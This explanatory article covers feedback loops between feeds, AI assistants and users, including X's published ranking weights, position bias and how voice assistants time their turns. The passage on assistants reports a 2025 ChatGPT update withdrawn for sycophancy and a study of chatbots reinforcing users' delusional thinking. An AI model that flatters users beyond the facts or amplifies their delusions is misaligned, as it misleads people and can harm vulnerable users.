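# Feedback loops between recommender systems, AI assistants and their users

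## What is a feedback loop between a recommender and its user?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for a particular user. Recommender systems fill the main feed of TikTok, the home page of YouTube and the radio stations of music services. They record how people respond to the items and use those records to choose what to show next. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's output changes what a person does, which in turn changes the system's later output. AI assistants, which hold conversations by text or voice and run on large language models, form similar loops.

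Suppose a woman's friend falls ill. For two weeks the woman watches videos about the illness, first on symptoms and treatments, then patients' diaries. The friend recovers and the woman stops worrying. She would like her cooking videos back, but her feed keeps showing her videos about the illness. She skips most of them. Occasionally she watches one to the end, and the feed then shows her more.

Ace Bannon, a 19-year-old in Utah, had much the same experience, according to *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bannon became curious about autism after learning that many of his best friends were autistic. Videos on the subject, many of them about childhood trauma, took up more and more of his feed, and he soon wanted his old feed back. The Post collected the watch histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering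 14.8 million videos, and sorted the videos by topic. It then measured how the number of videos on a topic changed between the 50 before a given video and the 50 after it, depending on whether the user watched or skipped that video. On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching a cat or political video in full, and 2.2 skips to cancel the effect of a mental health video.

TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. The comparison is also observational, so it cannot separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the people who watch such videos. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post, suggested that the topic may keep appearing because people want it only sometimes.

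### What the system records and what the person wants

Two weeks of watching gave the system *implicit feedback*, the signals that software reads from behaviour, such as watch time, skips, clicks and return visits. *Explicit feedback* is what a user gives deliberately, such as a rating, a survey answer, a tap on "not interested" or a written instruction to the feed. Most platforms collect implicit signals and few ratings, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). Their models therefore learn to predict behaviour. For each user, item and context, the model estimates how likely the user is to click, watch or buy, and the feed puts the items with the highest ranking scores on top.

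Companies judge the outcome mainly by *engagement*, the measured use of a product (time spent, clicks, replies, messages sent), and by *retention*, the share of users who come back after a given time. If the woman watches eleven illness videos in a row one evening, her engagement is high. If she opens the app again the next morning because the videos left her uneasy, that counts towards retention.

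Her *revealed preference*, inferred from her behaviour, is for more videos about the illness, but her *stated preference*, what she says when asked, is for fewer. *User goals* are what a person wants from the system on reflection, whether or not their behaviour in the moment matches, and hers might be to unwind for half an hour and go to bed. Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to goals, since people answer surveys carelessly or say what sounds respectable. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) makes a similar distinction between behaviour, preference and value, and adds that exposure to an algorithm may reshape a person's values over time.

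A user's revealed preferences can match their goals for weeks and then diverge. Wolfe (2026), in *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken*, describes Jasmine Barnett, an accountant in Atlanta whose feed filled with breakup videos days after she left her boyfriend. She welcomed them at first, but after several weeks she wanted to move on and tried to block them, and they came back. Another woman told Wolfe that such videos had made her feel "seen" and had helped her cope. Both women were shown much the same subject matter, so a rule that removed all breakup videos would have helped Barnett in the later weeks but deprived the other woman of something she valued.

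### Three variables

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the loop with three variables: what the system shows, what the user engages with, and what the user thinks, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. When a user engages with some kinds of item more than others, the recommender, which optimises at least partly for engagement, shows more of those kinds. Seeing them changes what the user thinks, which makes the user more selective, and the cycle repeats.

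De Pasquale and colleagues write the user's part of this as a pair of equations. In simplified notation, let *x* be the user's internal state, *r* the recommended content and *y* the user's behaviour, at step *t*:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

The first equation describes how content affects the person, and the second describes how the person's state and the content together produce a click or a skip. The recommender has its own equations, which take *y* as one of their inputs but never *x*. When the friend recovers, the woman's state changes for a reason outside the loop, and the system can detect the change only if her behaviour changes too. If she still stops at every third illness video out of habit, her record looks almost the same as that of someone who is still worried. A system can reduce this uncertainty by *exploration*, which means showing items to learn how the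 user responds when it cannot predict the response well.

Stray and colleagues prefer this scheme to three older terms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, the activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in 2011, and "rabbit hole" has been a metaphor for online searching since at least the mid-1990s. Researchers have since defined these terms inconsistently. Pariser defined a filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us", which describes any personalised feed. Another author applies the term to groups who choose to talk mainly among themselves, which requires no algorithm. A third definition is a decline over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. Two studies using different definitions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether recommenders cause filter bubbles without contradicting each other.

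A later review, *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It examined 129 studies and attributed much of the disagreement to differences in method. Studies that measured who connects with whom, or applied computational methods to platform data, often found echo chambers, while surveys and other studies of all the media people use tended not to.

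The three-variable scheme breaks the question into causal links that researchers can test one at a time: from engagement to what the system shows, from what it shows to what the user thinks, and from what the user thinks back to engagement. It also rules out the common shortcut of inferring influence from a narrow feed, since the user may disregard what the feed shows. The scheme allows for limits too. A loop may stabilize because the system enforces some variety, because the user has limited time, or because friends and family also influence the user. Designers directly control only the link from engagement to what the system shows.

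In 2023 Stray and colleagues judged that each link probably exists in some form, and that the effects are often small and depend on context. They knew of no study that had measured all three links consistently on a real platform. They proposed a test lasting about six months. A browser extension would first inflate a user's engagement with extreme videos, to see how the feed changes. Researchers would then alter the feed's contents, survey users' attitudes before and after, and check whether their engagement changed too.

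### Four speeds of adaptation

Within a session, the system can respond to a swipe in seconds without changing its model, because the swipe changes the model's input. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Qin et al., 2025) describes a short-video system that reorders the queue on the user's phone in response to scrolling and likes. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes SONA, a Yandex Music recommender that keeps a live profile of each listener's last 72 hours, up to 1,000 events, and merges it with a much longer history.

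The longer history may be one reason a feed can keep showing videos about a worry that has passed. *Beyond Item IDs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video recommender at Google in which one component follows the most recent interactions in real time and another summarises up to 2,000 past ones. For a person who watches a hundred videos a day, 2,000 interactions go back almost three weeks, enough to cover the whole fortnight of the friend's illness. The long history is also useful, since an upgrade that extended it from 800 interactions to 2,000, along with other changes, raised Google's measure of "satisfied watch time" by 1.42%.

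**Retraining** changes the model itself. Because the model learns from everybody's behaviour, what one person does slightly alters what strangers see. SONA's engineers deliver new model weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions, every 10 minutes. The median delay between a listening event and a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. *CS3* (2026), a paper on a different production system, reports that the usual delay in the industry is under an hour and often about 30 minutes. Companies have a commercial reason to update models quickly. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found on data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that a model's accuracy falls quickly without updates and recovers sharply after one.

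**Through A/B tests.** An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. The company keeps the version that does better on its chosen measure, so users' combined behaviour determines which design is kept. Yandex tested SONA for seven days on smart speakers, with 15% of users in each group. Compared with the existing system, SONA increased active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. A week is too short to show whether listeners tire of the selection later, and Yandex has held back full deployment until it can run a test over several months. Its engineers had also noticed that SONA drew on a smaller part of the catalogue than the old system.

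A feedback loop can run through users' own habits, because people form theories about the algorithm and act on them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 participants and a music player they had built, so that they could vary what people believed about the algorithm while controlling what it played. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half of participants reported adapting in this way on real platforms. Some keep several accounts for different moods, and some ignore things they like to avoid getting too many of them. A user may therefore skip something they like so that it doesn't affect their recommendations, and a system that treats every skip as dislike will misinterpret that skip.

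### Assistants and the timing of turns

An assistant and its user form the same kind of loop, with replies in place of recommended items. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, match the two loops step by step: the service observes behaviour, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents, and receives another response. But an assistant gets richer information. A feed has to guess the woman's worry from her watch time, whereas she tells an assistant about it in her own words, and the assistant can ask a question that draws out more. The assistant also writes a new reply rather than choosing from existing videos. *Feedback by Design* (2026) adds that the user's goals, and what would count as a good answer, can change during a conversation.

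Li and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant adapts. It can use what the user said earlier in the same conversation, it can retrieve stored memories from previous conversations, or its developer can train new weights. A stored note that the friend is ill may lead the assistant to ask a kind question a month later, or an unwelcome one. Developers also run A/B tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had done well on these measures, then began to withdraw it within days because the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant.

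*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such loops in real conversations. It analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs far better than one in which influence runs only from user to chatbot. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next messages, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and took about 0.8 of a turn to halve. The chatbot's earlier messages also influenced its own later ones, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and this was the largest influence over whole conversations. The method detects which messages tend to precede which, so it cannot prove cause. The 19 people were also an extreme sample, many of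 them from a support group for those who felt harmed by chatbots, so the study does not show how often this happens among ordinary users.

Conversation also involves *turn-taking*, which is how the parties settle who acts or speaks next, and when. In a feed this is mostly simple: the user swipes and the next video starts. In speech both sides have to work it out as they go. *Everything Counts* (2025) distinguishes the turn-taking norms that people follow and negotiate from the statistical or rule-based mechanism a voice agent uses to try to fit those norms. The right moment to speak depends on more than whether the other speaker has paused. *DuplexGen* (2026) points out that the same half-finished sentence may call for silence, a short "mm-hm" or a full reply, depending on whether the assistant is acting as, say, a tutor or an interviewer. *Full-duplex* systems have the most options because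 they can listen and speak at the same time.

Timing is thus part of both the system's output and the data it can learn from. Suppose the woman says "I keep thinking about my friend" and pauses. If the assistant immediately gives facts about the illness, it chooses the subject of the next few minutes. If it waits, she may say that the friend is well again. If it cuts her off often enough, she may learn to speak in short, complete commands, which give the system less to learn from.

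A dispute about whether behaviour is good evidence of what people want underlies all of this. It may be the best evidence, since it is plentiful, current and free of the flattering answers people give in surveys. But Lerman argues that it may mislead systematically, because fast emotional reactions are easier to record and predict than considered judgements. A system can therefore become very good at predicting what people will do next while serving them badly.

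## How does a feed turn a swipe into the next recommendation?

When the woman whose friend fell ill skips another video about the illness, the app records the skip and how many seconds she watched. The catalogue is far too large for the recommender to examine in full, so it chooses the next video in stages. It retrieves a pool of candidates, predicts how she would respond to each, combines the predictions into a ranking score and adjusts the resulting order. It then adds her response to the video it shows her to the log, which it uses to choose the next one.

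Much of what outsiders know about these stages comes from X, formerly Twitter, which has published parts of its source code since March 2023. X ranks posts of all kinds, not only videos, but like YouTube and Instagram, it first retrieves candidates and then ranks them.

### Retrieving candidates

By the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, too many for a single ranking model to score each time someone opened the app, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) explain in *Agentic AI*. The first stage therefore narrows down the items with a method that needs less computation.

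*X For You Feed Algorithm*, a GitHub user's repost of X's description of its January 2026 code, names two main sources of candidate posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts with two neural networks. One turns the user's profile and recent activity into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

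Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for illness and one for cooking. After two weeks of illness videos, the woman's list might be (0.9, 0.1). A patient's diary at (0.8, 0.2) then scores 0.74, while a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Real embeddings are much longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings. The calculation takes little computing time because the platform can prepare the posts' lists in advance.

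Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted keywords. The ranking model orders the remaining posts, so it cannot promote a recipe that the first stage did not retrieve. The woman's history therefore affects both which posts become candidates and how they are ranked.

### Predicting actions and adding up the score

The ranking model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions in response to a candidate post. X's January description lists 15 actions. Eleven are broadly favourable, such as liking, replying, sharing, following the author or pausing on the post. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

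Facebook makes some of the same predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how long a user will look at a post and whether the user will share it, take a screenshot of it or join a group. One input to the screenshot prediction is whose posts the user has captured in the past 180 days. The system also predicts whether the user would press "Show more" if the button appeared. Explicit feedback thus enters the score partly as a prediction, since a recommender can estimate how likely the woman is to press "not interested" on a video she has never seen.

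The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here *p* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* is the weight the company gives that action. In the following invented example, finishing a video has a weight of 1, a like 5 and "not interested" −10. Video A is a patient's diary and video B is a noodle recipe.

| | Finish | Like | "Not interested" | Score |
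|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Video B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Video B after two skips | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.25 |

The recipe, video B, ranks first initially, though the diary would rank first if the feed ranked videos only by how likely the woman is to finish them. If she then skips two other recipes because she has already cooked both dishes, the model lowers its estimate that she will finish B from 0.40 to 0.10. B's score falls to 0.25, below the diary's unchanged 0.30, so the feed goes back to showing her a video about illness even though she wanted more cooking videos.

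A weight of −20 for "not interested" would have prevented this, because the diary would score −0.10 and the recipe 0.15 even after the skips. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much the reaction counts, which is a judgement by the platform. More data can show that a probability is wrong, but not whether a like should count as much as five finishes.

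Li and Gao also criticise the use of a sum, because enough of one action can always make up for the absence of another, which they call "engagement fungibility". They class likes and reposts as fast reactions and replies and quotes as slow ones, and measured both in posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility sources. An additive score lets the low-credibility posts compensate with likes. In a simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold reduced the advantage considerably. This result is simulated, and it relies on replies being a sign of thought, although some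 replies are quickly typed insults.

### The weights X published, and those it left out

X released its rebuilt recommender on 20 January 2026, after its owner Elon Musk had promised new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The release showed which actions the model predicts, that the system adds them up, and that blocks, mutes and reports count against a post, but it did not give the weights. In skills.sh's *x algo scoring*, a copy of the scoring code from before May, each weight has a name, such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT, but no number. The code therefore doesn't show how much a reply counts relative to a like. In the version X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes.

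The same gap exists in the older code, which X updated in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the feed backwards from the finished timeline to the models and data behind it. They found 13 points where the running code depended on something X had not released. For instance, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of 0.0. Those values would give every post the same score, so X must set the working values elsewhere.

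Publishing the weights of X's ranking model would not explain how the model uses its inputs. In 2023, a line of code multiplied the scores of accounts with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer ran in 2025, but the model still received the author's verification status as an input. Anyone could read the old rule, but to find out how the model uses the checkmark, a researcher would have to run it on posts that match except for the author's checkmark. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, because the role of X's Grok model in ranking remained unclear.

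X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). According to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, and X's Keith Coleman said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves.

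*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis whose author read the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234. The blog is unofficial, but its figure for replies matches Li and Gao's, and its figure for links matches Antipov's.

The weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take each action, not the likes and reports a post has already collected. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have almost no effect.

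The weights also keep changing. In the thread *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with Anthropic's Claude, reports that X had changed the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72 by about the start of December 2026. Mick presents this as a heavier penalty, and it did grow relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20, from about 2.2 copied links to 2.8. But the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79. A ranking depends on how the weights compare with one another, so it is hard to tell what the feed favours from a single weight.

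The same thread describes labels for posts that fish for replies, and quotes X's explanation that the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because its last switch is missing from the public code. Outsiders also cannot check, for any release, that the published code is the code X runs.

### Re-ordering after the score

The feed adjusts the scores before setting the order on the screen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a discount for repeated authors in the August code. An account's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Such a rule could change the winner again in the invented example. If the woman's feed already contained a higher-scoring video from the patient who made the diary, the diary's score would fall from 0.30 to about 0.19, below the recipe's 0.25.

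Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. This favors original posts from followed accounts. Bekavac and Mayer found similar default discounts in the 2025 code, where both applied to a reply from an account the user did not follow, leaving it with 56.25% of its score.

A further step compares the candidates with one another and skips some high-scoring posts that are too similar to the rest. X can also lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Without this kind of exploration, a new post might never get the responses that would show whether people like it. Finally, X selects 50 posts to show 35, because a last check removes spam, violent posts and other material that breaks its rules. The software that inserts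 advertisements may then reorder the posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable posts.

### Two routes to real-time adaptation

A recommender can respond to a swipe in two ways, and a compact way to write the prediction shows both:

p = f(h, v; θ)

Here *h* is the user's recent history, *v* is the video, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A swipe can change *h* immediately or change *θ* through further training.

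In the invented example, the recipe's finish probability fell from 0.40 to 0.10 after two skips, which requires no further training. The model may already have learned from millions of other sessions that people who skip two recipes usually skip the third. Once the woman's history includes the two skips, the same model predicts a lower probability. X's ranking model works this way. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and it takes as input the sequence of things a user has liked, replied to and shared. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature from the model.

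Facebook's public description includes many such hand-designed features, for example the number of posts on a topic that the user liked in the past 30 days. A like raises that count immediately and stays in it for 30 days. If the woman liked illness videos for two weeks, her count would not return to zero until 30 days after her last like.

A feed can also respond slowly even when its inputs are fast. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store the score and reuse it when the post competes with different ones. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds and reuses them if at least 500 are available. A user who likes a post and refreshes the feed a minute later may therefore see a ranking that doesn't reflect the like.

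The second route is to keep training the model on a live stream of responses. Each time the feed shows a video, it creates a training example that consists of the data available at that moment and the viewer's response. If the model gave the recipe a 40% chance and the woman skipped it, a training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that would have produced a lower estimate:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L

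*L* measures how wrong the prediction was, *∇L* is how that error changes with each parameter, and *η* is a small number that limits the step size. In 2022, ByteDance engineers described Monolith, a large system of this kind. It matches each user action with the data the model had when it showed the item, trains on the pair, and sends many of the changed parameters to the live model within minutes.

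If thousands of viewers abandon a newly uploaded video within the hour, continuous training can make the system less likely to recommend it to anyone, including people who have never seen it. A fixed model can react to a change in one person's behaviour, but it does poorly with videos or trends that did not exist when its training ended. Yandex's music recommender SONA therefore combines continuous training with reacting to changes in each listener's behaviour.

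Continuous training is biased toward responses that arrive quickly. A skip takes seconds, but a purchase may take days, and regret about a wasted evening may never be recorded. Engineers must decide how long to wait before they treat a missing response as a "no". If they wait only a few minutes, the model learns quickly, but mostly from immediate reactions and little from slower ones.

### Why a log of clicks is not a log of tastes

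The feed's next predictions depend on a log of people's responses to the items it happened to show, in the order it showed them. *Position bias* is people's tendency to respond more to items near the top, whatever those items are.

In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) measured the pattern in a feed they had built for the social network Bluesky. The feed shows posts about research papers from accounts the user follows, with the newest first. They examined 5,201 likes that users gave within 30 seconds of opening the feed, and grouped the posts by the highest position each had reached. A user was about four times as likely to like a post that had reached the top as one that had never risen above fifth. The drop was steeper for reposts.

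The feed orders posts by time, so no algorithm put the most likeable ones on top. But the data are observational, and timing could explain part of the difference. For example, someone may open the feed just after a friend announces a paper in order to like the announcement. Greenwood and Garg note that only an experiment with randomised order could rule this out. An earlier study they cite comes closer to such an experiment. It looked at an email from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that lists new papers in an order its senders regard as random. The paper at the top got 33% more views and 27% more citations. Position therefore seems to matter even when it is unrelated to quality, though the fourfold difference on Bluesky may also have other causes.

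A simple model separates attention from taste:

P(like) = P(user looks at the post) × P(user likes it, having looked)

Suppose a feed shows one post first and another fifth, and the user would like either one 5% of the time after looking at it. If the user looks at the first place 80% of the time and the fifth place 20% of the time, the log will contain four times as many likes for the first post. A recommender that doesn't correct for position will rate the first post higher and put it on top again, where it will gather more likes.

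Engineers can correct for this by dividing the like rate at each position by the chance that the user looked there. The rates of 4% and 1% then both become 5%. Engineers need a good estimate of that chance, and the most reliable way to get one is to shuffle some users' feeds, which makes those feeds worse for a while.

In a feed that fills the screen with one video at a time, the viewer sees at least the start of every video shown, but position matters in other ways. For example, the viewer is more tired by the fortieth video of the evening than at the first. There is also no correction of this kind for videos the feed never showed. After her two weeks of worry, the woman's log contains hundreds of responses to illness videos and only a few to recipes, mainly because the feed showed her few recipes.

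### Conversations as a signal

Adding information from outside the feed is one way around the limits of such a log. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions of the world, it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts, reels and advertisements they see. Meta said at the time that more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. In its example, a person who chats with the assistant about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

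Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religious or political views, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. It made no such commitment about posts and reels. If the woman asks Meta AI what her friend's diagnosis means, the question should not lead to advertisements for treatments, but the announcement does not rule out using it to recommend more videos about the illness.

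Such conversations could help correct a feed, for instance if the woman tells the assistant that her friend has recovered and that she is tired of the subject. But people also ask about things they don't want to see again. Meta compared a chat about hiking to posting a reel about hiking or liking a page about it. That comparison suits a hobby better than a frightening diagnosis, which a person may want to discuss once, in private, and then stop thinking about.

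## How does a voice assistant know when to speak?

When the woman tells a voice assistant about her friend's illness, the software must work out whether she has finished or only paused to think, because she doesn't swipe to end her turn. It can cut her off by answering too early or keep her waiting by answering too late. People face the same problem in every conversation, and researchers have studied recordings of ordinary talk to find out how people solve it.

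### How people take turns

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, described turns as built from units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. While a unit is under way, a listener can tell roughly what it will take to complete it. The point where it could be complete is a *transition-relevance place*. A speaker has the right to talk until the first such point, where these rules apply in order:

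1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking that person a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may continue, and the same rules apply at the next possible end.

"I keep thinking about my friend" could be a complete turn, but it doesn't require anyone to speak next, so a listener may speak or wait for more. A question such as "Is it serious?" would oblige the listener to answer. If the woman stopped after "I keep thinking about my", it would still be her turn, however long the silence.

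The rules also explain why people often talk at the same time, but only briefly. Rule 2 gives an advantage to whoever starts early, so two people may begin together, or a listener may start talking while the speaker is still drawing out the last word. Most overlaps therefore happen near a point where one of the speakers can stop.

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, tested whether this holds across cultures. In all ten languages they studied, speakers generally avoided overlap and kept silences between turns short. According to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap between a yes/no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, ranging from about 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Expanded transition spaces* reports a longer average gap of 750 milliseconds between questions and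 answers in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of Australia, though from only 62 exchanges.

A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short for a listener to notice the silence and then think of something to say. Producing speech takes over 600 milliseconds (Levinson and Torreira, 2015, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*). In laboratories, people need 600 to 800 milliseconds just to name a drawing of a common object, and a second or more to prepare a simple sentence (Meyer, 2023, *Timing in Conversation*). Listeners must therefore predict when a turn will end and prepare their answer before it does.

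In one experiment that Meyer reviews, participants answered quiz questions in which the decisive clue, such as "007" in a question about James Bond, came either early or late. They answered about 300 milliseconds faster when it came early, which suggests that they began planning their answers while still listening. Falling pitch, a lengthened final word or a tag such as "isn't it?" can help listeners predict the end of a turn, though speakers use these cues inconsistently.

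People do not always plan a reply as early as they can. In another experiment, participants waited to describe four pictures while a partner described four others. Eye tracking showed that they usually looked at their own pictures only when the partner was about to name the last object. Planning while listening takes effort, so it makes sense to put it off when the other person will clearly talk for a while.

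### Waiting for silence

Voice assistants have mostly waited for silence instead of predicting the end of a user's turn. In a typical design, a voice-activity detector separates speech from other sound, and the software treats the turn as over once silence has lasted a set time. A speech-to-text model then transcribes the words, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio in a single model, which made replies faster and preserved more of the speaker's tone, but it still waited for silence.

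An invented example shows the difficulty. A woman says "I keep thinking about my friend", pauses for 0.4 seconds, adds "because she was so ill", pauses for 0.9 seconds and ends with "but she's fine now". The assistant takes 0.7 seconds to transcribe her words, write a reply and synthesize the speech.

| Silence threshold | Pauses mistaken for the end | Delay after she has finished |
|---|---|---|
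| 0.3 seconds | Both | 1.0 seconds |
| 0.6 seconds | The longer one | 1.3 seconds |
| 1.0 seconds | Neither | 1.7 seconds |

With the shortest threshold, the assistant starts to answer one second after she first pauses, when she is already 0.6 seconds into her next clause. It may offer sympathy for an illness that is over. The longest threshold lets her reach the good news but makes every reply slow, including the answer to "what time is it?". None of the thresholds can produce a gap of 0.2 seconds, because the other steps alone take 0.7 seconds. These steps can take much longer in real systems. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research voice bot that needed 2.7 seconds on average to produce its first sound.

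A better detector can use the words as well as the silence. *HiThink Turn* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that processes speech in 240-millisecond pieces. It judges whether an utterance is complete separately from whether the user wants a response, while older detectors treated these as one question. For example, "I keep thinking about my friend" is complete but may need no reply. If the user interrupts with "No, stop, I meant the other", the assistant should stop talking before the user finishes the sentence.

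To train the detector for interruptions, they used a language model to find the shortest opening of each utterance that showed the user wanted a response. When the system acted on these openings instead of waiting for the complete request, it responded to 98% of interruptions, up from 89%, and its average decision time fell from 3.4 seconds to 1.3. But the detector still relied partly on silence. It sometimes mistook a finished English sentence for an unfinished one, and adding 0.3 seconds of silence to the recording corrected 61.5% of those errors.

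### Listening and speaking at the same time

A full-duplex model needs no separate detector. The French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, the precursor of the current systems, in 2024. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) describes Moshi's three parallel streams: the user's speech, the model's own speech, and the text of what the model is saying. The streams advance together in steps of 80 milliseconds. To stay quiet, the model has to predict a silence token at every step, in the same way that it predicts a word.

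Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, an announcement from May 2026, applies a similar idea to audio, video and text. In each cycle, which the company calls a *micro-turn*, the model takes in 200 milliseconds of input and then generates 200 milliseconds of output. As the blogger Sean Goedecke explains, a language model is always either reading or writing, but it can switch between the two so quickly that it seems to do both at once.

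During the woman's 0.9-second pause, such a model would have about four chances to stay silent, answer, or say "mhm". Linguists call a short listener signal like "mhm" a *backchannel*, and people use it to encourage the speaker to go on. The model can also speak without waiting for a pause, so a user can ask it to correct mispronunciations as they happen or count push-ups on camera. An assistant that waits for the user to stop talking might say "Sure thing!" to the push-up request and then stay silent, because the user doesn't speak while exercising.

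Thinking Machines argues that separate turn detectors will fall behind because they are much less intelligent than the model they control, while timing built into the model should improve as models grow. This is still a forecast, because the company's larger models are still too slow to run this way and detectors such as HiThink Turn are also improving.

Listening while speaking can also disrupt an assistant's own speech. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs trained in the same way. One mixed the user's audio directly into the model's input, and the other kept it in a separate memory that the model could access. The mixed design answered spoken questions better, but if it failed to stop when a user interrupted, the user's words could make the sentence it was producing incoherent. The separate memory largely prevented this.

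A model that must produce sound every fifth of a second has little time to reason, so Thinking Machines pairs its fast model with a slower one that works in the background. The fast model sends the slower one the whole conversation, keeps talking, and brings in the results at a suitable moment.

OpenAI's GPT-Live, which reached ChatGPT users in July 2026, divides the work in the same way. Its full-duplex voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool, and at launch it handed harder questions to GPT-5.5. If the woman asks what a new treatment involves, the voice model can say that it will look this up and keep talking with her in the meantime. This works only for short waits. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) notes that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". OpenAI's engineers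 therefore prepare the background model when the call begins, before the user has asked for anything.

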